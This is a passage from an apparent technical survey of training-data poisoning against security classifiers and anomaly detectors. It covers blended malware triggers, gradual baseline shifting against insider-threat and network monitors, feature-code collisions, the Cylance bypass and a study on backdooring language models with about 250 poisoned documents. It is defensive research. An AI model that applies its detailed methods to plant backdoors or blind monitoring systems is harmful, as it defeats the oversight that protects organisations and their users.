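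A trigger also stands out if no clean file has the same combination of values. Severi and colleagues therefore designed a blended trigger from values that occur together in real benign files. They first chose a value that usually indicates a benign file, then discarded all files without it and chose the next value from those that remained, continuing one feature at a time. The finished trigger matched hundreds or thousands of clean files and was much harder to screen out.

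Blending made short triggers somewhat less effective. With 8 features and 6,000 poisoned examples, the LightGBM detector caught 23.7% of the malware that carried a blended trigger, compared with 2.8% for the conspicuous one. With 16 features, it caught less than 0.1% in both cases.

The team also attacked a neural network, which resisted better. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the network caught 11.1% of malware with a blended 16-feature trigger and 0.8% with a blended 128-feature trigger. More poisoned examples did not always help the attacker. With a conspicuous 16-feature trigger, the network caught 21% of the malware after 3,000 poisoned examples, but 54% after 12,000.

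### When the attacker can set only 17 features

These results apply to an attacker who can give malware any feature values, which is not possible with real files. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which sorts items such as function names into a fixed number of counters and is very hard to control, so Severi and colleagues could set only 35 features directly. They kept just 17 of these because some depend on each other. For example, a file's total number of sections depends on its number of writable sections.

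With triggers limited to those 17 features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the LightGBM detector still caught 56% to 83% of the malware carrying them. The blended trigger was the weakest. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made the attack about as strong as the unrestricted attack was at 1%.

Some files could not carry the trigger, mostly because they were already larger than the file size it required. The team tried the LightGBM trigger on 100 randomly chosen pieces of malware, and only 47 could carry it and still behave maliciously. Of 100 benign programs, 75 could carry it, and all of those still counted as harmless. These failures are less of a problem in the training data, where an attacker can use any suitable benign file, than in the malware the attacker wants to protect.

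Practising on a substitute model or with only a fifth of the training data had cost the unrestricted attacker little. These handicaps mattered more in combination:

- With 17 features and a substitute model, the attacker reduced detection to 54.5% for LightGBM and 56.8% for the neural network.
- With 17 features, a substitute model, a fifth of the data and a blended trigger, the attacker reduced LightGBM's detection by about 11 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40 points at 4%.
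- With 17 features and no knowledge of the model beyond its answers to queries, the attacker reduced LightGBM's detection to 44.6%, at the price of much more computing time.

An insider with permission to edit the training data could write any value into the stored vectors. But the company's feature code will later extract features from the malware file, and those features must contain the trigger. The insider therefore needs a trigger that a working program can carry, unless they can also change the feature code.

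Severi and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors for other file types. In a set of 10,000 PDFs, a trigger of 30 features and a poisoning rate of 1.5% reduced the average detection rate for malicious files containing the trigger to 21.1%, although results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. Drebin, the linear Android detector, still caught 42.9% of malicious apps containing the trigger at a poisoning rate of 2%. The team added only hardware and permission entries to the apps to keep them working.

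### Tolerance for one file or one author

A trigger that works for any malware protects far more than most attackers need. Shapira and colleagues tried to protect a single malicious file. They gave it a trigger made of structural features that don't affect what the program does, and put the same trigger into the benign training files that most resembled it. They repeated this for 23,400 malicious files.

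The attack required a lot of poisoned data. The team had to poison 4.1% of the training set for LightGBM and 3.7% for a neural network to cut detection of the target to 50%, and 8.7% and 7.5% to cut it to zero. They attribute the large amount to the small number of features in the trigger. Attacks with randomly chosen benign files also worked, but less well.

In the strongest attack, LightGBM's overall accuracy fell from 97.87% to 97.12%, which Shapira and colleagues regard as barely any change. But on EMBER's 200,000 test files, that drop is about 1,500 extra errors, more than 20 times the typical variation from drawing a different set of test files. A team that compared each new model with the last would have good reason to investigate.

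The volume would also be a problem for an outsider. A rate of 8.7% means about 52,000 files in this training set. Shapira and colleagues estimate that poisoning a public source thoroughly enough would take a few million uploads. They suggest hiding the trigger in a popular code library instead, so that other people's programs would carry it into the training data. An insider with permission to add or edit training data would need neither method.

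*Jigsaw Puzzle* protects all of one author's malware and needs much less poison. Programs by the same author tend to share features, and the attacker searches for a trigger that works only in combination with those features. This is possible in a neural network because the effect of one feature can depend on others. For example, a trigger might lower the score of this author's malware by four points and that of other malware by one.

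The attacker finds the trigger on a private substitute model by repeating two steps. They first adjust the trigger so that the model classifies the author's malware as benign but classifies other malware and benign apps as before. They then retrain the substitute on benign apps that carry the adjusted trigger. A penalty for each additional feature keeps the trigger short. When the trigger stops improving, the attacker adds benign apps that carry it to the real training data.

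The experiments used about 100,000 Android apps for training, with 10,000 features each, and treated each malware family as the work of one author. The team poisoned only 0.1% of the training set, about 100 benign apps. Across ten families, 74% to 98% of each family's malware got past the detector once it carried the trigger. The F1 score on clean apps stayed within 0.003 of its original 0.926.

The triggers were less selective than the team had intended. Between 9% and 66% of other malware also got through when the researchers gave it the trigger, and the share was highest for families whose usual features are common in other malware. Other malware authors would not know the trigger, but the more malware it works for, the more likely a defender is to find it by trying out combinations.

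The attack worked even when the detector had been trained on correctly labeled malware from the same family. In tests on three families, the researchers put two thirds of each family's malware into the training data with correct labels, and at least 88% of the malware carrying the trigger still evaded detection. Attackers who had only a tenth of the training data succeeded in 49% to 95% of cases, depending on the family. When the researchers built the triggers into real apps, which also added some unwanted features, the success rate was 79% to 93%.

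An attacker with a narrow target may still need many poisoned examples. *Jigsaw Puzzle* needed about 100 apps to protect a family, while Shapira and colleagues needed tens of thousands of files to protect a single program reliably. The two studies used different datasets and detectors, but their triggers also differed. *Jigsaw Puzzle* could draw on thousands of features and used up to 47 of them, in apps that have about 50 features on average, while Shapira and colleagues had only a few available.

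### Share or number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, across all the model and training-set sizes they tested. Most of the studies above report the amount of poison as a percentage, which suggests that larger training sets need more of it. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model.

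Whether this also applies to a malware classifier depends on how many clean files share the attacker's feature values. If the toy company collects ten times as many files, the rare combination will occur in about 200 malicious and 50 benign ones, and the attacker will need more than 150 additions instead of more than 15. The number grows in proportion to the dataset. But if the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs in clean files, collecting more clean data adds no examples of it, and the original number of additions may be enough. In a language model's training text, a phrase that nobody else writes would be such a trigger.

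Triggers in malware classifiers fall between these two cases. Every file has a size and a number of sections, so as a dataset grows, more of its clean files have some of the trigger's values. With a blended trigger, more of them also have all of its values. An attacker who blends the trigger in to avoid detection may therefore have to add more poison as the company collects more data.

The malware studies do not show whether a classifier's tolerance depends on the share of added examples or their number, because Severi and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle* and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* all kept the amount of clean data fixed. But *Weaponizing Ground Truth* does show that a small number can be enough, since 100 copies in a set of 169,000 protected a single piece of malware. Near-copies of one file fall within a tiny region of the feature space, which may contain few other files even in a much larger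 dataset.

For a company with 50 million training files, the same attack would take 100 copies if success depends on the number of copies, and 30,000 if it depends on their share of the training data. The difference matters most to an outsider, who has to get every copy collected with the wrong label.

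## How gradual additions change what an anomaly detector calls normal

An anomaly detector learns from unlabelled records of normal behaviour, so an attacker has no labels to falsify but can supply records that are slightly unusual and still pass. The detector adds these to its baseline, which shifts until records that would once have raised an alarm also pass. The effort this takes depends mostly on how long the detector keeps old records and who supplies the new ones.

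### The cost of moving an average

Kloft and Laskov calculated the effort this requires for their averaging detector, which raises an alarm when a value is more than a distance r from the average. In the earlier example of files opened per day, the average is 40 and r is 30. Suppose the baseline holds n = 1,000 daily counts and an insider plans to copy 130 files in one day. That count is 90 above the average, or 3r, so the average has to rise by 2r, to 100, before the insider can copy the files without raising an alarm.

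The detector does not learn from records it flags, so each record the attacker adds can lie at most r from the current average. When a baseline of m records with average c takes in a new record x, the new average is

c′ = c + (x − c)/(m + 1)

The attacker gains most by placing x exactly r from the average, in the direction of the forbidden point, which moves the average by r/(m + 1). The first such record is a count of 70, which raises the average by 30/1,001, or about 0.03 files. The next can be slightly higher.

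If the detector keeps all its history, m grows and the steps shrink. After i added records, the average has moved by D radii, where

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) records. A shift of two radii requires at least 1,000 × (7.389 − 1), or about 6,389. The number needed grows exponentially with distance, so a shift of four radii would require at least about 53,600.

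If the detector has a fixed memory of n records, each addition replaces an old record and the steps stay the same size. After i additions, the shift is D = i/n radii, so when n = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes 2,000 records and a shift of four takes 4,000. Kloft and Laskov proved this formula for a detector that stores only the average and gives each new record a weight of 1/n. It also holds on average for a detector that discards a random old record.

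Many companies would use a rolling window, which drops the oldest record when a new one arrives, but this is no safer. Dropping clean records reduces their influence on the average, and by the same arithmetic about 1,160 additions are enough. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old record most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored records varied. In their simulations, the average still moved in proportion to the number of additions, and faster when the data had more features.

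### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These figures assume that every new record comes from the attacker. In practice normal records arrive too, and they pull the average back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the new records, and the average has already moved by a distance d. An attacker's record pushes it outwards by r/n, while a normal record pulls it back by d/n on average. The two effects cancel when

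v × r = (1 − v) × d, so d = r × v/(1 − v)

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift in the average, measured in radii, approaches the attacker's share of the data divided by the remaining share, and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the cap is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, which is 1.6 files in the example. To move the average by D radii, the attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the data, which is two thirds for a shift of two radii.

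Some real attacks need a much smaller shift. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web exploit against a detector trained on real web requests. The exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, a simulated attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

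The cap also depends on the detector continuing to accept all normal records as its average moves, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call artificial. In reality, some normal records would fall outside the boundary and stop pulling the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe earlier state and pauses learning if the false-positive rate rises above a set limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

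### Assumptions that an insider can break

Kloft and Laskov's results assume that the attacker can only add records, that the normal records come from an unchanging source centred on the original average, and that r and n stay fixed. Insiders with more rights can break each of these conditions.

| Insider's action | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Edit a stored record | Adding 60,000 to one stored count raises the average of 1,000 records by 60, the whole shift needed |
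| Delete half of the normal records at random | A 5% share becomes 9.5%, and the cap doubles from 0.053 to 0.105 radii |
| Delete only the low counts | The average rises without any added records |
| Raise r from 30 to 45 | The shift needed falls from two radii to one, and the share needed from two thirds to a half |
| Cut the memory from 1,000 records to 100 | The cost of a two-radius shift falls from 2,000 records to 200 |

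Deleting normal records works because v/(1 − v) is the ratio of the attacker's records to normal ones, so halving the normal records doubles it. An insider who can set the threshold r to 90 needs no poisoned data, because the detector will then pass 130 files immediately, but that change would be easy to find if the company records who changes thresholds. A single count of 60,040 would also be conspicuous, but the insider could instead add 60 to each of the 1,000 counts.

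### Boiling frogs in network traffic

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a more complex baseline. Their detector monitors a backbone network for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. On Abilene, a US research network, four such directions accounted for most of the variation in traffic across all the links. The detector subtracts the part of each new measurement that lies along these directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

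Because PCA bases its normal patterns on variation in traffic, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, in irregular amounts along the route of the planned flood. PCA then includes variation along that route among its normal patterns, and the flood leaves a smaller remainder. Nelson's (2010) thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes an attacker who sees only the traffic at one entry point. This attacker adds chaff when traffic there is above average, in amounts that increase with the excess.

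An earlier paper by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), measured the effect of one week of such chaff. Without chaff, the detector missed 4% of floods. The miss rate doubled when chaff increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and it rose to 24% when the average increase was 10%.

The attacker can also spread the poisoning over several weeks. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The chaff accepted one week shifts the baseline, so the detector accepts more the next week. The researchers named this method after the folk tale of the boiling frog. Rubinstein and colleagues found that when traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, half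 of the floods went undetected. Nelson tested weekly growth in chaff of between 1% and 15%. Fast growth raised the miss rate within a few weeks, while slow growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

Nelson's attacker cannot alter other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports that the detector learns from. An insider with permission to edit the stored measurements could add the variation to them directly, without sending any chaff.

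### A baseline built on medians

Antidote, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, replaces variance with a measure based on medians. The counts 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 have a mean and a median of 40. If an attacker changes the 42 to 400, the mean rises to about 112, but the median stays at 40. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from 1.6 to 161, while the median distance from the median stays at 1. Antidote searches for the directions in which this median distance is largest, so a few extreme measurements have little influence. It also sets the alarm threshold with a formula that allows for more large remainders in normal traffic.

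According to Nelson, moderate amounts of chaff made the PCA detector little better than random guessing. Antidote, a version designed to resist chaff, performed only slightly worse with 10% chaff. On clean data, it did almost as well as the PCA detector.

An attacker can shift a median too. If the attacker supplies 5% of the records and puts them all above the median, the median moves to the 53rd percentile of the normal data. With 40%, it moves to the 83rd percentile, and with more than half, the attacker can put it anywhere. An insider who can delete normal records may be able to reach more than half.

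### Sensor readings from industrial plants

Anomaly detectors also monitor water levels, flow rates and other sensor readings in industrial plants. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct normal sequences well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

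Kravchik and Shabtai assume an attacker who has taken over a sensor and knows everything about the detector's neural network, including when the plant retrains it. For example, the attacker might want to report a low water level while the tank overflows. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alert, so the attacker has to send a series of false readings that gradually change what the detector accepts, without any of them raising an alert. Kravchik and Shabtai generated these readings with two methods, one that interpolates between normal readings and the planned attack, and another that calculates how each false reading would change the retrained network.

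On synthetic signals, the poisoning worked only for some types and sizes of attack. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. The other sensors probably help, because one false reading must stay consistent with many true ones. The poisoned network must also still reconstruct normal data without false alarms.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*, used data from the same plant but gave the attacker direct access to the training set. They added recorded attacks to it, presented as normal operation, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. In separate tests, they added random noise to normal records, which made little difference. The table shows results for eight of their 11 detectors.

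| Detector | F1 score with clean training data | Lowest F1 score in any test |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.439 |
| Local density | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.565 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.733 |

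Adding 1%, or about 2,770 records, cut the sequence autoencoder's score from 0.881 to 0.440 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to 0.335. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new reading to the fifth-closest training record, so five similar attacks in the training data can make another attack like them look normal. PCA and histograms summarise the whole dataset, so a small number of added records barely changes the summary.

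PCA did well here because the attacks, unlike chaff, were not designed to change the patterns it learns. Ozbek and colleagues chose recorded attacks at random or by their closeness to the average. They also reset every detector's threshold using clean, labelled data, which a poisoned pipeline may not have. Even when trained on clean data, the stable detectors missed more attacks, with a miss rate of 42% for the isolation forest and 31% for PCA, compared with 20% for the sequence autoencoder.

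The two studies used different autoencoders, but the attackers' access probably explains much of the difference in results. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker had to get every false reading through a sensor and past the detector. Ozbek and colleagues' attack records went straight into the training set, as they would if an insider had permission to add data. The resistance that Kravchik and Shabtai found is therefore weak evidence that a detector would resist such an insider.

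### When the person watched supplies the baseline

Monitoring tools that compare each employee with their own past behaviour are easier to poison. The employee supplies all the data (v = 1), so there is no limit to how far they can shift what the tool treats as normal.

Suppose the detector averages an employee's last 30 working days, again with an average of 40 files and an r of 30. The employee opens 70 files on the first day and slightly more each day after that, staying just within the limit. On the 37th day they can open 130 files without raising an alarm. This takes less than two months and requires no access to the training pipeline.

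Comparing employees with their colleagues makes this harder. In a team of 20 where everyone contributes equally, one person supplies 5% of the records and can move the team's average by only 1.6 files. But team members work differently from one another, so a shared baseline needs a larger r, which gives everyone more room for unusual behaviour.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. It estimates how well an employee fits with a document, database table or internal website. One neural network takes in facts about the employee, such as who they meet and whose code they review. Another takes in a list of the resource's previous users. The detector treats an access as suspicious when the two networks' outputs are far apart. Google trains the networks on real accesses, which it assumes are harmless, and on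 randomly mismatched pairs of employees and resources, which stand in for suspicious accesses.

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, generating 980 recorded events. The team then copied these events into the training data as normal activity and retrained the model.

- With up to 4 copies of each event, analysts who checked the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events would still find some of the attacks.
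- With up to 16 copies, they would have to check 1 in 10,000.
- With 256 copies or more, the model found the attacks less well than random selection would.

At 256 copies, the poison made up about 250,000 of the 10 billion events in the training set, or roughly 0.0025%. This small share was probably enough because few other records linked similar employees to those resources.

An ordinary employee would need about 64 eight-hour days to produce 256 copies of one access, because Facade stores no more than one access per person and resource in any two-hour period. The first access would still get a high score. But someone with permission to add records to the training data could insert all the copies at once.

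Employees can also influence Facade without waiting for retraining. Each visit adds an employee to the resource's list of past users, which makes their next visit look less suspicious. Employees could also arrange meetings with people who use the resource, though Kantchelian and colleagues expect that unusual meetings would attract attention. Even without poisoning, Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files that belong to their normal work.

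### Poisoning a drift detector

Attackers can also try to poison drift detectors such as CADE, which pick out files unlike the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* simulated a company whose analysts check the 500 most unusual files in a month, out of about 6,200 in one of the two datasets. The attackers supplied harmless files that carried a trigger, and the company retrained its classifier and its drift detector on them.

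Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against drift detectors built on an autoencoder, which must place similar files close together and still reconstruct each one. The researchers attribute this to the limited room near the centre of the benign group. With more poisoned files, the network moves files with the trigger farther out to keep them distinct, and malware with the same trigger moves with them. In one test with a small network, the average distance of this malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. The distance did not rise in every test, and a larger network showed no steady increase on the same dataset.

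With 100 poisoned files, 87% to 100% of malware carrying the trigger evaded the classifier. But the poisoning explains little of this, since the same changes to the malware had worked against an unpoisoned classifier at least 95% of the time.

### Adapting to real change

A detector that learns from every accepted record cannot distinguish slow manipulation from a real change in behaviour, because both consist of acceptable records that lie on the same side of the average. A longer memory slows both kinds of change by the same factor. If a new project raises everyone's daily count from 40 files to 60, a detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 records needs about 690 new records to move its average halfway to 60. With a memory of 10,000, it needs about 6,900, and it raises more false alarms in the meantime. The number of records an attacker needs for a two-radius shift also rises, from 2,000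 to 20,000.

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard has a similar drawback. A real change in normal behavior also causes false alarms, so the detector may stop learning when it most needs to adapt. Someone then has to decide whether the change is genuine and, if it is, restart the updates. An insider with that job could approve a poisoned baseline.

The number of people whose records show a change can help distinguish tampering from a real change in work. A new project shows up in most employees' records, while an attacker's additions usually come from a few accounts. Access controls that limit each contributor's share of the training data can therefore restrict an attacker without slowing the detector's response to a change that affects everyone. These limits help less when one person's job changes, because only that person's records show the change.

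Companies can also delay training on new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-positive rate before training on it. A slow attack may pass every daily or weekly check, so it helps to compare the new baseline with a much older one as well. Growth of 5% a week looks small but compounds to 89% over 13 weeks.

Facade needs less frequent retraining because it keeps its learned rules separate from current facts. Google updates the facts about each employee's colleagues every day, so the model can handle a change of team without retraining. A model whose training data ended a year before the simulated attacks detected them about as well as a newer one at the low false-positive rates that analysts can manage. Google could therefore spend months checking a training set before using it, although the lists of past users would still change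 with every access.

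## How changes to feature code create tolerance without bad data

Someone who can change the feature code does not need to add, relabel or alter training records, as the attacks described so far do. If the code gives a malicious file and a harmless one the same feature vector, the model cannot tell them apart, even when every record and label is correct.

Let f be the feature code and g any model that works on its output. Two files x and x′ form a feature collision if f(x) = f(x′), which means g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for every g. Retraining, adding clean data or using a better algorithm changes g, but no model can distinguish the two files unless f changes.

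### A collision in the toy detector

The toy company's decision tree flags every file in the rare leaf (more than eight sections and fewer than ten imports), where 20 of the 25 files in the untampered training data are malicious. Suppose a neighbouring leaf, for files with exactly eight sections and fewer than ten imports, holds 40 malicious and 360 benign files. That leaf scores 10%, so the detector passes every file in it.

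A feature developer now caps the number of sections at eight. A malware file's vector changes from (12, 7.1, 5, 0) to (8, 7.1, 5, 0), which is also the vector of a harmless file with eight sections. If entropy and signatures don't separate the two groups either, the retrained tree puts all 425 files in one leaf. Only 60 of them are malicious, so the leaf's score is 14% and the detector lets them all through.

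On the trusted test set, the cap causes 15 extra errors, the same number as adding 100 benign files to the training data. Ten times as much clean data would undo that poisoning, because 100 added files would no longer be enough, but it would not undo the effect of the cap. With the cap in place, 600 of 4,250 files would be malicious, so the score would still be 14%.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If m malicious and b benign files share a vector, any model misclassifies at least as many of them as the smaller of m and b. The company could catch the 60 malicious files by flagging every file in the leaf, but it would also flag 365 benign ones.

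The cap can also work without retraining. If the developer puts it only into the code that runs on customers' computers, the old tree receives an 8 for a file with 12 sections and passes the file immediately. A test on vectors that the earlier code computed would still show 97% accuracy.

### Where information disappears

Feature code and the steps around it discard information at many points, usually for good reasons.

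| Change | What the model loses | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a feature | Any difference that only this feature showed | The feature is slow to compute or seemed useless in tests |
| Capping | Differences between values above the cap | Extreme values distort training |
| Binning (replacing values with ranges) | Differences within a range | Small differences are often noise |
| Hashing | Which of the items that share a counter was present | Millions of names must fit into a vector of fixed length |
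| Filling missing values | The difference between an unreadable value and an ordinary one | Many training programs need a number in every position |
| Scaling | Small differences, if the code then rounds the result | Features with large values would otherwise dominate |
| Deduplication | How often a pattern occurred | Copies give one piece of malware too much weight |
| Sampling | Some rare kinds of file, or their true share | Training on everything costs too much |
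| Exception list | The model's influence over the listed files | Customers complain about false alarms |

Capping can even be a security measure. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, trained PDF malware detectors on how often certain keywords occurred in each file, capping the counts at 20. Without a cap, an attacker could push the model as far as they wanted by repeating a keyword. The cap did not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it left the detectors unable to distinguish 20 copies of a keyword from 2,000.

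Filling in missing values can change a verdict directly. The toy company's original rule subtracts a hundredth of the number of imports from the entropy and flags scores above 6. An unsigned file with an entropy of 7.1 and 20 imports scores 6.9 and is flagged. If the parser cannot read the import table and the feature code fills in the average, 120, the same file scores 5.9 and passes. A separate feature that records the parsing failure, as in EMBER2024, would preserve the information that the import count was missing.

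Scaling alone loses no information, because it is reversible, but rounding the scaled values can. If the code divides every import count by the largest one and rounds the results to three decimal places, all the counts stay distinct when the largest is 1,000. A single file with 1,000,000 imports would turn every count below 500 into zero.

Deduplication and sampling change how many examples support each verdict, without merging different vectors. If the 20 malicious files in the rare leaf are variants of three programs and the company keeps one variant of each, the leaf holds 3 malicious and 5 benign files. Its score falls from 80% to 37.5%, and the detector lets new variants through. Putting the removed examples back would solve the problem in this case.

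These preprocessing steps can also remove an attacker's pattern before it reaches the model. According to *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance industry, this may happen to attackers who don't know the preprocessing. For example, if all their poisoned records share one city and the code drops the city field, the model never receives the pattern. An insider who can read the code can tell which patterns will reach the model.

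### Images that change when they shrink

Image-scaling attacks exploit collisions in code that nobody has tampered with. Most neural networks for images accept only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the code first shrinks each picture. A crude scaler that keeps every eighth pixel in each direction uses only one pixel in 64. An attacker who changes only those pixels can replace the whole small picture while the large one looks almost the same.

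Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide poison from people who check training images. In one experiment, the trigger was a black square that appeared clearly only after the image was shrunk. With 5% of the training images altered, the attack worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square did not make it less effective. In another, the large pictures showed cats and were correctly labeled, but the network received cats blended with a faint dog and learned to classify that dog as a cat.

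The attacker has to know the scaling method and the network's input size, and Quiring and Rieck consider it plausible that an insider would. They used the default scaling method in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, so a developer could introduce the weakness by keeping the default. Other scaling methods can prevent the attack.

### Tables and shared features

Most security models work on tables of features rather than images, and backdoors in tabular data have been studied much less. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack that uses the conversion of categories into numbers, lists only a few earlier studies. Their findings differ on which features make the best trigger. One study used the six least important features. Another, on an attack called Tabdoor, found that importance made little difference, though the most important features worked slightly better. The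 main version of Tabdoor set the top three features to their most common values, because values outside the normal range are easy to notice.

Many companies compute features once and keep them in a feature store, a shared database that supplies several models. There seems to be no published research on attacks against feature stores. In principle, a cap in the store would create the same collision in every model that uses the capped feature. If a malware detector and an email filter both read the capped section count, the cap could cause both to miss the same malicious file, so their agreement would not confirm that a file is safe.

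### Poisoning the choice of features

An attacker without access to the feature code may still be able to influence it, because many pipelines choose their features automatically from the training data. Xiao and colleagues tested this with LASSO, a method that fits a linear model by minimising

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the model drops those features. A larger λ drops more features. Xiao and colleagues also tested ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and spreads the weight more evenly across features, and the elastic net, which combines both penalties.

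They started with 114 PDF keywords and training sets of 300 files. Their attack adjusted each poisoned file step by step, in whichever direction most increased the model's error. To measure the effect on feature selection, they compared the top k features before and after the attack with an index:

(r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k))

Here d is the total number of features and r is the number that both selections share. Identical selections score 1. Two random selections of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives a score of 0.

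LASSO's score fell almost to zero when less than 5% of the training data, about 15 files, was poisoned. Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost at will. When 20% was poisoned, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. The attack worked about as well when the attackers had only similar data, not the real training set.

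This is limited evidence for a hidden tolerance, because the attack aimed to cause as many errors as possible, and any company would notice an error rate of 20%. Xiao and colleagues also describe a subtler aim, such as keeping a spam filter from selecting the words that a spammer often uses, but they did not test it, and their training sets were tiny. An insider who can change the feature code doesn't need to poison the data, since they can remove such words from the feature list.

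### The Cylance case

In 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network, usually classified malware as harmless if it also contained text from a popular online game. The published accounts attribute this tolerance to engineering decisions, not to sabotage.

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product's feature code turned each file into 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text. The network then calculated a score, which an exception list could override if the file closely resembled one of a few dozen kinds of program, including the game.

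The researchers thought it would be too hard to make malware resemble a listed program across thousands of features. But they suspected that Cylance had retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the game's text now counted as strong evidence of harmlessness. Their tests confirmed the bias, although the retraining remains a guess.

The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the game's text raised the WannaCry ransomware's score from −1,000 to 545. In a test on 384 other malicious files, about 84% got through. The success rate in Cylance's own tests was 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

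The game text outweighed everything else in the malware's score. For example, if ten suspicious properties each add 1 to a file's danger score and 40 pieces of game text each subtract 0.5, the total falls from 10 to −10. This was not a feature collision, because the malware and the game still had different vectors. More varied training data could correct such weights but could not undo a collision.

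BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, denied that the bypass was universal. It described the problem as a way around one component of the product in certain circumstances, and announced three changes:

- The parser would detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score.
- The model would detect when some features carried too much weight.
- The features that were easiest to tamper with would go.

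In September 2019, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* reported that, at BlackBerry's request, the testing company SE Labs had tried to get altered malware past the updated product. The product stopped all of it. The next day, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to stop this particular text. But it thought the remaining features would almost certainly let attackers find something similar, and it advised customers not to rely on a single layer of detection.

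Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some files' attributes. Skylight Cyber's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, argued that the bias would be hard to remove because it was meant to prevent false alarms about games. The case is relevant to insiders because an honest engineer who wants fewer false alarms and an insider who wants a tolerance could ask for the same exception. In this case, the honest request alone let most of the tested malware through.

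### The order of the training data

Changes to the code that trains the model can also create a tolerance, even when the data and features are sound. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on one small batch of examples at a time. The method relies on the batches being random, but few teams check that they are.

The order of the training examples matters because each adjustment starts where the last one ended. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 5, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's value. If the examples have the values 0 and 10, the parameter goes from 5 to 2.5 and then to 6.25. In the reverse order, it goes to 7.5 and then to 3.75.

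Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of one pass through N batches as

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + …

where θ₁ stands for the starting parameters, η for the step size and Lⱼ for the error on batch j. The gradient ∇Lⱼ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and ∇²Lⱼ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batches come earlier, and an attacker can try to make it as harmful as possible.

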